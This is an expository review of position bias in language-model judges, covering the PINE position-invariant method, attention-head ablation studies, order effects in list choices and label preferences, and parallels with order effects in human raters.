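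Chen and colleagues tested Claude-3.5-Haiku, Qwen-Plus and GLM-4-Plus as judges, and each changed its verdict on more than 45% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Outside researchers can examine attention weights only in open models because, as Yi and colleagues note, most commercial models do not give users access to them.

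## Experiments that make a judge's computation blind to order

In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed how pairwise judges compute attention without changing the text the judges read. Their method, PINE (position-invariant inference), alters the causal mask and the positional encoding, the two parts of a transformer that respond to order, so that swapping the two answers cannot affect the output. It works on an existing model without further training. The judges, all from 2024, were two sizes of Meta's Llama-3, six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-1.5, and Qwen-2.5-72B.

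### How PINE hides the order

A transformer's feed-forward layers, and the matrices that produce its queries, keys and values, process each token separately and in the same way at every position. Token order affects the computation only through the attention mask and the positional encoding, and PINE changes both in every layer and attention head.

The new mask lets the tokens in each answer attend to all of the other answer. Within an answer, the causal mask still applies, because the model would otherwise lose information about word order.

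The new positions depend on which token is attending. Suppose the instructions and question take up 100 tokens and each answer takes up 300. In an ordinary prompt, the first answer has positions 101 to 400 and the second has 401 to 700. Under PINE, when a token in either answer attends, its own answer has positions 401 to 700 and the other answer has 101 to 400. Each answer's tokens therefore attend as if their answer came last, which suits a model trained to attend only to earlier tokens.

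A token after both answers, such as a word of the verdict, needs one of them to be nearer. PINE puts the more important answer there. The importance of an answer Y for a token i is

importance = (sum over tokens j in Y of softmax(q_i · k_j / √d)) / (number of tokens in Y)

where q_i and k_j are the tokens' query and key, and d is the length of each. The calculation leaves out the positional encoding, so the score does not depend on where Y stands. Dividing by the number of tokens matters because, in pilot experiments, the plain sum replaced the position bias with a bias toward longer answers. Each head ranks the answers afresh for each token, so one head can place X nearer to the verdict while another places Y nearer.

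The proof that the order of the answers no longer matters goes layer by layer. A token enters the network as a list of numbers that depends only on which token it is. If the lists entering a layer do not depend on the order of the answers, neither do the importance scores, the positions that PINE assigns from them, or the resulting attention weights. The layer's other operations treat each token separately, so the lists leaving the layer do not depend on the order either. The same holds for every later layer and for the final probabilities.

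The proof covers swaps of whole blocks of text. The judge has to name an answer in its verdict, so the label "Assistant A" must be inside the block with its answer and move with it. The usual swap test exchanges the answers but leaves the labels in place, so the answer that was labeled A is now labeled B. That changes the tokens inside the blocks, so the proof does not apply, and a judge that favors the letter A would still favor it under PINE. This matters because renaming the assistants was enough to reverse Claude-v1's preference.

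Wang and colleagues report one PINE score for both orders. The proof supports this only if each label moved with its answer when the order was swapped. The labels seem to have moved in one published example, about who created Superman. Assistant A's answer is short and Assistant B's is detailed, and after the swap Qwen-1.5-7B still describes Assistant B's answer as the detailed one.

A verdict with PINE takes about twice as long as an ordinary one. Getting two ordinary verdicts, one in each order, takes about as long, and averaging them also cancels a preference for a letter, because each answer is labeled with each letter once.

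### Which way the judges leaned

The researchers tested the judges on RewardBench, which has 23 datasets in four groups (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning). Each item has two answers, one known to be better. The judge writes a short explanation and then names A or B. It cannot call a tie. The table gives each judge's accuracy without PINE, averaged over the four groups, and the first-pick rate that follows from it.

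| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | First-pick rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-1.8B | 36.3% | 66.2% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.5-4B | 29.5% | 76.6% | 26% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 61.4% | 59.6% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5% | 66.3% | 51% |
| Qwen-1.5-32B | 74.2% | 74.8% | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.0% | 76.5% | 51% |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 79.6% | 69.5% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 87.2% | 80.5% | 53% |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 87.2% | 75.7% | 56% |

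Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to favor the first answer and smaller ones the second. This describes the Qwen-1.5 family fairly well, but the two Llama-3 models differ almost ninefold in size and pick the first answer equally often. Larger models usually have more layers, so the Qwen-1.5 trend fits the theory that additional layers move influence toward the start of the text. It also fits a simpler explanation. The two smallest judges are right only 51% and 53% of the time when both orders are equally common, so they can barely tell the answers apart, and position decides most of their verdicts.

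The figures for these two judges are also less reliable than they look. If every verdict named an answer, the accuracies in the two orders could not differ by more than the flip rate, because a verdict that is right in only one order must have flipped. For Qwen-1.5-4B they differ by 47 points, but the reported flip rate is 39%. Some of its replies may have named neither answer. The first-pick rate of 26% is therefore approximate, though the preference for the second answer is too large to be in doubt.

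A judge that picks the first answer about half the time overall can still favor the first position on some groups of pairs and the second on others. Llama-3-8B picks the first answer 57% of the time on Reasoning but only 43% on Chat-Hard, which includes pairs whose worse answer looks better on the surface. The rates are 54% and 45% for Llama-3-70B, and 54% and 44% for Qwen-1.5-7B. Each model uses the same prompt template and letters in both groups, so this is further evidence that the architecture alone does not determine which position a judge favors.

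### Where the reported gains come from

Wang and colleagues compared PINE with the ordinary judge on shuffled pairs, where the better answer came first or second at random. They report that PINE added 8 to 10 percentage points on Reasoning in most cases. Llama-3-70B rose from 78.9% to 87.6%, moving from 22nd to 7th among generative models in the benchmark's Reasoning ranking, ahead of two versions of GPT-4.

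The shuffled scores are a strange baseline. A judge's accuracy on randomly ordered pairs should be close to the mean of its accuracies in the two fixed orders, but on Reasoning, four of the nine judges scored lower on shuffled pairs than in either fixed order.

| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Mean of the two | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-1.8B | 43.3% | 57.2% | 50.3% | 48.4% | 60.1% |
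| Qwen-1.5-4B | 42.8% | 62.3% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 62.1% | 54.3% | 58.2% | 59.3% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen-1.5-32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |

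Shuffling can produce such a low score only by bad luck. Llama-3-8B changed its winner on 27.6% of the Reasoning pairs when the order was swapped. Given its accuracy in each order, it was right in both orders on about 59% of the pairs and wrong in both on about 13%. A random order should make it right on about half of the remaining pairs, but to score 65.3%, it would have had to be right on only 22% of them. The same calculation gives 15% for Qwen-1.5-32B.

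Random word choice does not explain the gap either, since the researchers set the temperature to zero. Their appendix gives results for every dataset but does not explain the low shuffled scores. Some other difference between the runs, such as how the scoring program handled badly formatted replies, seems a more likely cause than the order.

When measured against the mean of the two orders, Llama-3-8B's gain falls from 8 points to a quarter of a point. Llama-3-70B's gain falls from 8.7 points to about 3.5, which would still be useful. Across the nine judges, the average gain falls from 7.1 points to 3.6 on Reasoning and from 1.7 to 0.8 on the whole benchmark. Only the two smallest judges still gain more than 8 points on Reasoning, while Qwen-1.5-72B scores almost 7 points below its mean.

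The researchers also tried combining the two orders, which they call permutation. On the whole benchmark, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 65.9% with permutation and 66.7% with PINE, while Qwen-1.5-7B's was 61.3% with permutation and 61.5% with PINE. PINE had a clearer lead on Reasoning, with 73.4% against 69.0% for Llama-3-8B and 63.0% against 58.2% for Qwen-1.5-7B.

If PINE kept every verdict that a judge already gave in both orders, its scores would imply that Llama-3-8B was right on about 51% of the Reasoning pairs whose verdicts had flipped with order, which is about chance. Llama-3-70B would have been right on about 73%. A judge that can't use order has to rely on its ability to tell which answer is better, and the smaller model seems to have had little ability to do so on those pairs.

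Besides removing the order, PINE lets the first answer's tokens draw on the second answer, which may help the judge compare the two. It also moves whatever a head scores as important closer to the verdict. Either change could raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to position bias.

Accuracy can even fall when the bias disappears. On Chat-Hard, PINE scored below the mean of the two orders for seven of the nine judges. Wang and colleagues attribute this to weaker instruction following, since some judges answered the user's question instead of comparing the answers, or gave the verdict in the wrong format. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) offer another explanation in *Opening LLM Judges*. They tested 50 open judges on the hard part of LLMBar, a benchmark of pairs whose worse answer looks better. LLMBar also supplies many of the Chat-Hard pairs. Averaging the verdicts over both orders lowered accuracy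 from 48.3% to 45.6%. The judges preferred longer answers, which were usually wrong here, and their position bias had partly masked that preference.

### Blocking attention between the answers

PINE removes both order cues. To test one cue, Wang and colleagues ran a control that stops the two answers from attending to each other but keeps their original positions. They believe that the causal mask favors distant text and RoPE favors nearby text. If so, blocking attention between the answers should remove the mask's advantage for the first answer and leave RoPE's advantage for the second, so judges should shift toward preferring the second answer.

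The four-block example from the theory of attention routes supports the first half of this reasoning. With two layers and equal attention, blocking attention between the answers lowers the first answer's influence on the verdict from 0.27 to 0.19, because the first answer can no longer affect the verdict through the second. The second answer's influence rises from 0.15 to 0.19. The two influences are then equal, so any remaining difference must come from something else.

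On Reasoning, one of the two judges that the researchers tested behaved as the account predicts.

| Judge | Attention between answers | Better answer first | Better answer second | First-pick rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Normal | 80.3% | 66.0% | 57% |
| Llama-3-8B | Blocked | 43.7% | 66.7% | 39% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | Normal | 62.1% | 54.3% | 54% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | Blocked | 60.7% | 44.1% | 58% |

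Llama-3-8B went from favoring the first answer to favoring the second. Qwen-1.5-7B favored the first even more, although it also has a causal mask and RoPE. The two judges also moved in opposite directions on the whole benchmark. On Chat, blocking nearly eliminated both judges' preference. Llama-3-8B was right 81.0% of the time in either order, and Qwen-1.5-7B was right 67.7% of the time in one order and 67.9% in the other. This is consistent with the mask having caused their mild preference for the first answer on Chat. But RoPE should then have produced a preference for the second answer once the mask's effect was gone, and it did not.

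Blocking also lowered Llama-3-8B's mean accuracy on Reasoning from 73% to 55%, close to chance, so its new preference may come from losing the ability to compare two solutions. Like PINE, two other methods make the output independent of order. They block attention between the answers and give both answers the same positions. Llama-3-8B scored only 56.5% and 55.4% on Reasoning with them, so they evidently make the judge blind to order but leave it little ability to judge. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) proves a similar order-independence result for a method that also blocks attention, and tests the method on multiple-choice questions.

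The researchers base their account of the two cues mainly on a different task. They gave Llama-3-70B a question with 10 or 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and moved that document through the list. They took the difference in accuracy between the normal and the blocked model as the mask's contribution. It was generally largest when the useful document came early, which suggests that the mask favors early text. The blocked model's accuracy generally rose toward the end of the list, which they attribute to RoPE.

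The subtraction is valid only if RoPE alone causes whatever remains after blocking. But the blocked model also keeps the weights it learned in training, and RoPE alone had almost no effect in Chowdhury's untrained network. The rise toward the end could therefore come from learned weights that use RoPE to locate recent text.

In the same retrieval task, PINE scored on average 1.2 points higher than the ordinary model with 10 documents and 2.0 points lower with 20, but it avoided the ordinary model's poor results at its worst positions. Most of the benefit came from letting the documents attend to one another. Reassigning positions added an average of only 0.3 points with 10 documents and 1.5 with 20, but it is still necessary for the proof because the positional encoding would otherwise carry the order. *Set-LLM* (2025) also changes both the mask and the encoding, and proves that the output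 stays the same when the items of a set are reordered.

These proofs show that a transformer needs the mask or the positional encoding to have any position bias. A bias learned entirely from training data also needs one of these cues to tell first from second, so removing both cues eliminates a learned bias as well as one imposed by the architecture. PINE's success therefore cannot show which cue set the direction of the bias, or whether training did.

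A more informative experiment would start from PINE and restore one order cue at a time. If position bias returned with PINE's mask and the original positions, it would depend on the positional encoding, and if it returned with the original mask and PINE's positions, it would depend on the mask. The researchers ran the first variant on document retrieval and measured accuracy, but a version with judges would need to measure how often the judge picks the first answer. Even if the bias depended on the encoding, the model could still have learned it in training.

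### Switching off attention heads

Another approach leaves the mask and the encoding unchanged and looks for the parts of a judge that carry the bias. In the largest study of this kind, Mukherjee and Sitaram switched off attention heads in 41 open judges while the models were running. They ranked the heads by how much switching off each one changed the judge's position bias, then removed the top-ranked heads. This reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while removing random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on other benchmarks, by 51%.

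This is better evidence about cause than a map of attention weights, because disabling the heads changed the verdicts. It also counts against the idea that the mask alone causes the bias. Removing a few chosen heads and removing random ones had effects that differed more than tenfold. In the simple model with equal attention, the effects would be about the same, because the mask applies to every head alike and every head passes along the same advantage for early text. Much of the bias therefore depends on what particular heads learned to do.

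About half of the bias survived, though, and attention may not be the main route for it. Mukherjee and Sitaram estimate that 82% of the biasing effect reached the verdict indirectly, through later parts of the network, and that feed-forward layers passed on more of it than attention did. A common shortcut scores each component by how much it directly raises the probability of the verdict. Its ranking differed considerably from the one found by removing components (correlation 0.31). Layer 30 ranked highest under the shortcut and layer 18 under removal.

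The researchers also looked for the point at which a judge settles on its verdict. They replaced the internal numbers at the decision position with those from another run, a method called activation patching, and recorded the earliest layer at which this reliably changed the winner. The median of these layers was 58% of the way through the network, but the verdict became readable from the internal numbers only at about 91%. In a 32-layer judge, these would be roughly layers 19 and 29. The positions are approximate because the researchers tested only ten depths, with few pairs per judge.

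The result does not show what the important heads respond to. They might detect which answer came first, which one carries the letter A or which one is closer to the verdict, and the judge's training could have attached a preference to any of these. A head that encodes position could contribute to a preference in either direction, which may be why heads chosen on one benchmark can still matter on another even though a judge's lean can reverse between tasks. Mukherjee and Sitaram claim only that the components can influence a verdict, not that they have shown how a judge forms one without intervention.

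Other work points to similar layers. *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making* (Dimino, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of Qwen-2.5 models that choose between two financial options. A survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), describes research on financial advice that traced a position effect to the middle and late layers.

A judge's internal numbers can also help predict whether its verdict will flip when the answers are swapped. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on four judges' internal numbers, recorded with each pair of answers in a single order. On pairs they had not seen, the classifiers predicted flips better than a baseline that used other information from the same run, including the judge's choice. The classifiers may be detecting only that the judge finds two answers nearly equal, so this need not be a separate signal of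 position. The paper did not try to prevent flips.

Most other interventions on judges concern different biases. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved a judge's scores up or down by adding or subtracting a "bias direction" in its internal numbers, but their judges rated one answer at a time, so answer order could not affect the scores. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies how the rating format affects a judge.

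*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) applied this method, called steering, to judges that prefer their own answers. Three of its four vectors corrected 97% of the biased votes, while a reminder in the prompt corrected none. But the same vectors had trouble preserving votes that were already correct. An intervention on position bias would also need to be tested on correct votes, because a judge that stops favoring the first answer may also become worse at telling the answers apart.

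## Order effects in the choice itself

A judge could read both answers equally well and still tend to pick the first or last item in any list of choices. Measurements of recall or attention would not reveal this tendency. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) make this distinction in *Fragile Preferences*. One kind of position bias makes a model favor certain places in its input, whatever the tokens there mean, because of how attention and positional encoding interact. The other kind, which they study, makes a model favor an option because of its place in a list of choices.

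The swap test can't separate the effect of an option's place in the list from the effect of its place in the input, because swapping the options changes both. Better evidence comes from choices that require almost no reading, and from cases where the position bias changes while the layout stays the same.

### Good pairs and bad pairs

Yin and colleagues tested three small models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B) on two tasks. In one, the model had to name the better of two wall colors for a child's room. In the other, it had to act as a hiring manager and name the stronger of two candidates after reading their résumés. The model replied with a color or a name, so a preference for writing the letter A or B could not affect the result.

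Each task had four quality tiers. The colors ranged from Ideal, such as Robin's Egg Blue, through Fair and Plain to Harsh, such as Onyx. GPT-4o-mini wrote the résumés, which covered four professions and ranged from Best to Weak. Within each tier, the researchers looked for options that the model found about equally good. They ran every pair in both orders at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. They repeated each pair of colors 50 times per order and ran 768 résumé comparisons per model at each temperature.

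The table shows how often each model picked the first option at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Options | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Colors | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Colors | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Colors | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
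| Llama 3 8B | Résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Colors | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

In every row, the model prefers the first option in the top tier and the second option in the bottom tier. Where it switches depends on the model and the task. GPT-4o-mini still favored the first of two Fair colors but already favored the second of two Good résumés.

Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger model from 2025, was tested only in an extra experiment on pairs of colors. Its results suggest that the reversal isn't limited to the small models of 2024. But each color figure comes from a single pair, repeated 100 times. The repetitions are good evidence of how a model treats Onyx and Obsidian, but much weaker evidence of how it treats unsuitable colors in general. The researchers also chose pairs that were close for each model, which made large order effects more likely.

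Even so, this is better evidence that one judge can favor either position than the earlier comparison of GPT-4o-mini across two unrelated studies, because the model, task and wording stayed the same from tier to tier. It may also explain part of the disagreement between those studies. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini prefers the second of two news summaries, as it does here with all but the best résumés. Perhaps those machine-written summaries fell below the quality at which the model's preference switches, though nobody has tested this.

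### What recall and attention would predict

The causal mask and the positional encoding work the same way on Robin's Egg Blue and Onyx, so they can't by themselves make a lean reverse between the two. Uneven recall could in principle cause a reversal, as in the earlier model of a judge that recalls the first answer better.

The color question, however, requires almost no recall. The whole prompt is about 25 words long, and each color is one to three of them. The prompt contains no description for the model to attend to more or less closely, so its opinion of Onyx as a wall color comes from its training. Two such options are a few tokens apart, and the RoPE formula gives practically no difference in weight over that distance. Résumés put far more text between the starts of the first and second options, yet the pattern was much the same. Place in the list seems to matter more here than distance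 in tokens.

Choices among three options are even harder to explain by how a model reads them. The recall curve predicts that the middle of three good answers will be chosen less often. Each cell in the following table gives the percentages of choices that went to the first, middle and last color at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Ideal | Fair | Plain | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81 / 16 / 3 | 55 / 31 / 14 | 3 / 83 / 14 | 5 / 31 / 64 |
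| Claude 3 Haiku | 61 / 32 / 7 | 0 / 20 / 80 | 4 / 28 / 68 | 14 / 69 / 17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60 / 16 / 24 | 40 / 10 / 49 | 21 / 24 / 55 | 5 / 15 / 80 |

GPT-4o-mini strongly favored the middle color in the Plain tier, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in the Harsh tier. With résumés, GPT-4o-mini picked the middle one 82% to 92% of the time in every tier except the best. In the color test, Llama 3 8B never picked the middle color most often. For its Fair colors, it showed the familiar U shape, with most choices at the two ends.

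In the simplest reading account, each position has a fixed weight that multiplies the merits or faults of the option there. If three options are equally good, the one with the largest weight should win most often, and if they are equally bad, the one with the smallest. This account allows only one ranking of the three positions and its exact reverse. GPT-4o-mini ranked the Ideal colors first, middle, last. The reverse ranking makes the last color the favorite, as it was in the Harsh tier, but neither ranking makes the middle color the favorite. Llama 3 8B ranked the Ideal colors first, last, middle, so the middle color should have won in the Harsh tier, but Llama picked it 15% of the time. Fixed weights also fail to explain Claude 3 Haiku's choices in the Harsh tier.

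A more elaborate account, with weights that change with the content, could fit all of this, but much of the explanation would then come from the content.

Yin and colleagues conjecture that a model learns a reference point from its training data and contrasts each option with it. In behavioral economics, a reference point is the level against which people count an outcome as a gain or a loss. The contrast inflates options above the reference point, which leads to a preference for the first option, and penalizes options below it. This requires the contrast to be stronger for the first option than for the second. For pairs, the conjecture is therefore equivalent to the recall model with a larger sensitivity for the first answer, and it fails on triples for the same reason. The researchers say it is unclear how to extend the idea to three options, and in particular to the preference for the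 middle option. So the choice account describes these results more naturally than the reading accounts do, but it doesn't yet have a mechanism that predicts them.

### Broken ties and distorted preferences

A tendency to pick the first item would do little harm if it only broke ties. The larger surveys of judges are compatible with that, since they found that order matters most when the quality gap is small. In the harmful case, which Yin and colleagues call a distortion, a model prefers one option but picks the other because of the order.

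At a temperature of 0, a model that always picks the first option gives each option half of the wins over both orders, whether it is indifferent or has a preference that the order overrides. The three small models picked the same position at least 98% of the time in all twelve combinations of model and color tier, so the two cases looked identical in every combination.

The researchers address this by raising the temperature. In their example, a model assigns option X a value of 5 and option Y a value of 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. Without randomness, the first option always wins, X by 5.2 to 5.1 and Y by 5.3 to 5. Now suppose a uniformly random number between −0.4 and 0.4 is added to the first option's value. X wins from first place when the number is above −0.1, with probability 0.625, and Y wins from first place when it is above −0.3, with probability 0.875. Averaged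 over both orders, Y wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference that the bonus had hidden.

Real models don't add uniform noise, but the same principle applies. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that drawing a token from a model's probabilities is mathematically the same as adding random noise, scaled by the temperature, to each token's raw score and picking the token with the highest total. The noise follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. If the numbers in the example were raw scores, Y would win about 52% of the time at a temperature of 1.

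Preferences can be classified by comparing the model's choices in both orders. A preference is robust if the same option wins in both orders at temperature 0. It is fragile if the winner at temperature 0 depends on the order, but one option wins significantly more often across both orders at temperature 1. If neither option does, the model counts as indifferent.

Yin and colleagues collected 600 choices for each pair of colors at a temperature of 1. In eight of the twelve pairs, one color won significantly more often, with 54% to 65% of the choices. The same test on résumés found a significant preference in five of twelve pairs. The clearest was for a Mediocre résumé, which Llama 3 8B preferred 66% of the time. So in about half of the pairs, order did more than break a tie between equally preferred options.

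It is less clear how much this matters. In the formula for a pairwise judge, a fragile preference is one with a quality gap above zero but below b/g, the threshold under which position outweighs quality. Two options almost never have exactly equal scores, so with enough samples nearly every case of indifference would turn out to be a fragile preference. For a judge, the size of b/g matters more than whether the gap is tiny or zero. Also, the "inferior" option in these tests is only the one that the same model picks less often, and there is no outside standard for which of two similar reds is better for a child's room.

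*Utility Engineering* (2025) defends the milder view, that order effects are a strategy models learn for expressing indifference when a question forces them to choose. One piece of evidence is that a model of a system's preferences predicts new choices much better if it averages the answers over both orders. But averaging would help under either view, because it cancels a position bonus whether or not the bonus hides a small preference. The paper also reports that order effects become rare as models get larger but persist in frontier models.

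A test on actual judges, using answers of known quality, supports the distortion explanation. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared two ways to combine a judge's verdicts from the two orders. The first takes the winner in each order and then combines them, so a flipped pair usually becomes a tie. The second averages the judge's probabilities over both orders and then takes the winner. The methods give the same result when the two verdicts agree. For Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, with ties allowed and the judge writing an explanation, the first method was right 56.7% of the time and the second 73.1%.

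The gain must come from pairs on which the verdicts differed. On those pairs, the judge's probabilities still contained information about which answer was better, but the effect of answer order outweighed it. GPT-4o, which is less sensitive to order, gained only 0.3 points.

### Lists that leave little to read

Position also affects judges that evaluate one text at a time. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) asked six open models to grade an answer on a five-point scale, with a description of each score in the prompt. They kept the answer in the same place and listed the score descriptions in ten different orders, so that each score appeared in each position equally often. A judge that ignored order would pick the score in each position 20% of the time.

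On SummEval, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first description 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma-3-27B favored the last, picking it 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-120B was almost even. All six judges saw the same prompts. Five showed a statistically significant bias on both datasets that had human ratings, and GPT-OSS-120B showed one on only one of them. Better recall of early or late answers can't be the cause because the judged text never moved, though the judge still has to read the descriptions.

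These biases are much smaller than those for pairs of colors, but they matter in practice. When the researchers ranked several answers to each prompt, reordering the score descriptions changed the top-ranked answer for 15% to 41% of prompts. The bias persisted on scales of two, three, five and nine points.

In the same work, when a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, such as coherence and fluency, the order of the criteria also shifted the scores. That prompt did not list score options, so a tendency to pick options in certain positions cannot fully explain the order effects.

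Even with only two options, a preference for a label can be mistaken for a preference for a position. In *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 classify snippets of movie reviews as "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It usually chose B. It still chose B after they swapped the words so that B meant negative, which looked like a preference for the last option. But the model also chose B when they printed option B above option A, so it was following the letter. With the labels P and N instead, it classified 75% of the positive and 96% of the negative reviews correctly, compared with 100% and 15% with the original prompt.

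*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) uses the same idea on a much larger scale, with 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas across ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A consistent model that says yes when asked whether it approves of an action should say no when asked whether it opposes it. A model that says no both times might be drawn to the word "no", or to the last option in the prompt, since "no" usually follows "yes".

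Huang therefore asked both questions in both printed orders. Let d₁ be the pull toward "yes" when "yes" comes first and d₂ the pull toward it when "no" comes first, each on a scale from −1 to 1. Then

position effect = (d₁ − d₂) / 2 and word effect = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, d₁ was −0.91. The word effect accounted for −0.70 of this, and the position effect, which favored the last option, accounted for −0.21. This implies that d₂ was about −0.49, so the model leaned toward "no" even when "no" came first. An experimenter who tested only the usual order could have attributed the whole lean to position, although most of it came from the word.

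The two Google models leaned toward the first option on these questions, and every Claude model with a sizable position effect leaned toward the last. But with other pairs of labels, the same model could lean the other way. Huang concludes that the direction depends on the form of the question and isn't a fixed trait of a company's models. The leans were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided and vanished where it had a firm view. Order effects in pairwise judges likewise shrink as the quality gap between answers grows, but here the model had no answers to compare.

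In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the position GPT-5-mini favored depended on how the researchers asked for its verdict. It favored the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its verdict openly, but the last by 12.9 points in a forced choice and by 23.3 points in a yes/no question. Most other models in the study showed little order effect. GPT-5-mini is one case, but it is hard to see how its recall of the options could make it favor opposite positions when asked in different ways.

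### Writing an explanation before the verdict

If the bias arises in the choice, an explanation written beforehand might reduce it by giving the judge reasons to rely on. Wang, Zhang and Choi expressed a judge's verdict on each pair of answers as a number between 0 and 1 and compared the numbers from the two orders. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average difference was almost the same with an explanation (0.086) as without one (0.087), but the average squared difference was larger with an explanation (0.083) than without one (0.037).

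Squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and shrinks every value between them. With an explanation, the two averages are almost equal, so nearly all of the order effect came from complete reversals on roughly 8% of pairs. Without an explanation, the same average effect came from smaller shifts on more pairs.

The researchers attribute this to sharpening. A judge may give A a probability of 0.6 before it writes anything, but close to 1 once it has written an argument for A. In the formula for a pairwise judge, this can be modeled as multiplying both b and g by ten, which leaves the threshold b/g unchanged. With the earlier values of b = 0.5 and g = 1 and a quality gap of 0.3, swapping the answers changes the better one's chance of winning by 0.24 before sharpening and by 0.88 afterwards. At a gap of 0.8, the change falls from 0.21 to 0.05. Sharpening therefore makes the order effect extreme on close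 pairs and nearly removes it on clear ones, without changing the importance of position relative to quality.

An explanation can also make a judge more accurate, which would mean it raises g by more than b. Small judges that had to name the better answer benefited most. Averaged over both orders, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench was 74.2% with an explanation and 68.6% without, while Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, scored 69.7% with an explanation and 48.8% without. With an explanation, GPT-4o did slightly worse on RewardBench and slightly better on MT-Bench.

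Models trained to reason at length give mixed results too. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges were more consistent with their thinking mode on than off for every bias tested, including in a test that reversed the order of the answers. But *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that such models consistently favor the last option on pairs taken from human preference data, though order affects them less on factual questions.

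The conjecture is that the training examples contain long reasoning followed by a final answer, so the models learn to treat earlier text as reasoning and later options as conclusions. This is plausible, but DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, showed a similar bias, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

One reason for such disagreements, according to Huang, is that models don't always reason when asked to. At the low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning on 96.5% of questions. At the maximum setting it did reason, and its bias toward the last option shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its bias toward the word "no" remained. A study that reports only whether thinking was switched on may be comparing two conditions that hardly differ.

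### Two stages of one process

Supporters of an architectural explanation can correctly reply that a list preference needs positional information as much as a recall effect does. PINE hides the order of the answers, so it removes a learned habit of picking the first one along with any other order effect.

The two accounts may therefore describe successive stages. The mask, the positional encoding and the attention heads that respond to order give the judge information about each option's position. Training then determines how the judge responds to it, and that response can depend on the quality of the options, the labels and the form of the question. If so, it is unsurprising that Mukherjee and Sitaram could reduce the bias by removing heads and that judges still differ in which answer they favor.

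The direction of the bias reversed between tiers of résumés, between two ways of asking GPT-5-mini for a verdict, and under different labels in Huang's tests. These reversals point to the second stage, because a direction set by the first stage should stay the same as long as the options keep their positions. The architecture could still contribute to the strength of the bias, and there could still be a default direction that appears when nothing in the prompt pushes the other way.

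An experiment could separate an option's rank in the list from its position in the input by adding neutral text between two options, or between the last option and the question, without changing the list itself. A bias that changed with distance would belong to the first stage, while one that stayed the same would depend only on rank. Yin and colleagues come closest to this test with their two tasks, one using colors and the other résumés, but the tasks differ in much more than length.

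## Order effects in human raters and whether judges inherit them

Language models learn from text people wrote, and developers train many of them further on people's choices between two answers. Order affects people's judgments too, so a judge might have learned its position bias from either source. If so, judges should favor roughly the same positions as people do, and by a similar amount unless training magnifies the effect.

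### Order effects in human judgment

In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch read a list of traits to two groups of people. One group heard that a person was intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. The other heard the same words in reverse order and formed a less favorable impression. Psychologists call this a primacy effect, but it is an effect on judgment rather than recall, since six words are easy to remember. Asch thought the first traits affected how people understood the later ones.

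Survey researchers found similar order effects in lists of options. In 1987 Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin analyzed an American survey that asked people to choose the most desirable qualities in a child from a printed list of 13. Respondents saw the list in different orders, and more of them chose a quality when it was near the top. The effect was strongest among respondents with less schooling and weaker vocabulary. Krosnick and Alwin's explanation was that people who want to finish quickly and with little effort settle for the first acceptable option. They expected the last options to have the advantage when an interviewer reads the list aloud, because those are freshest in memory.

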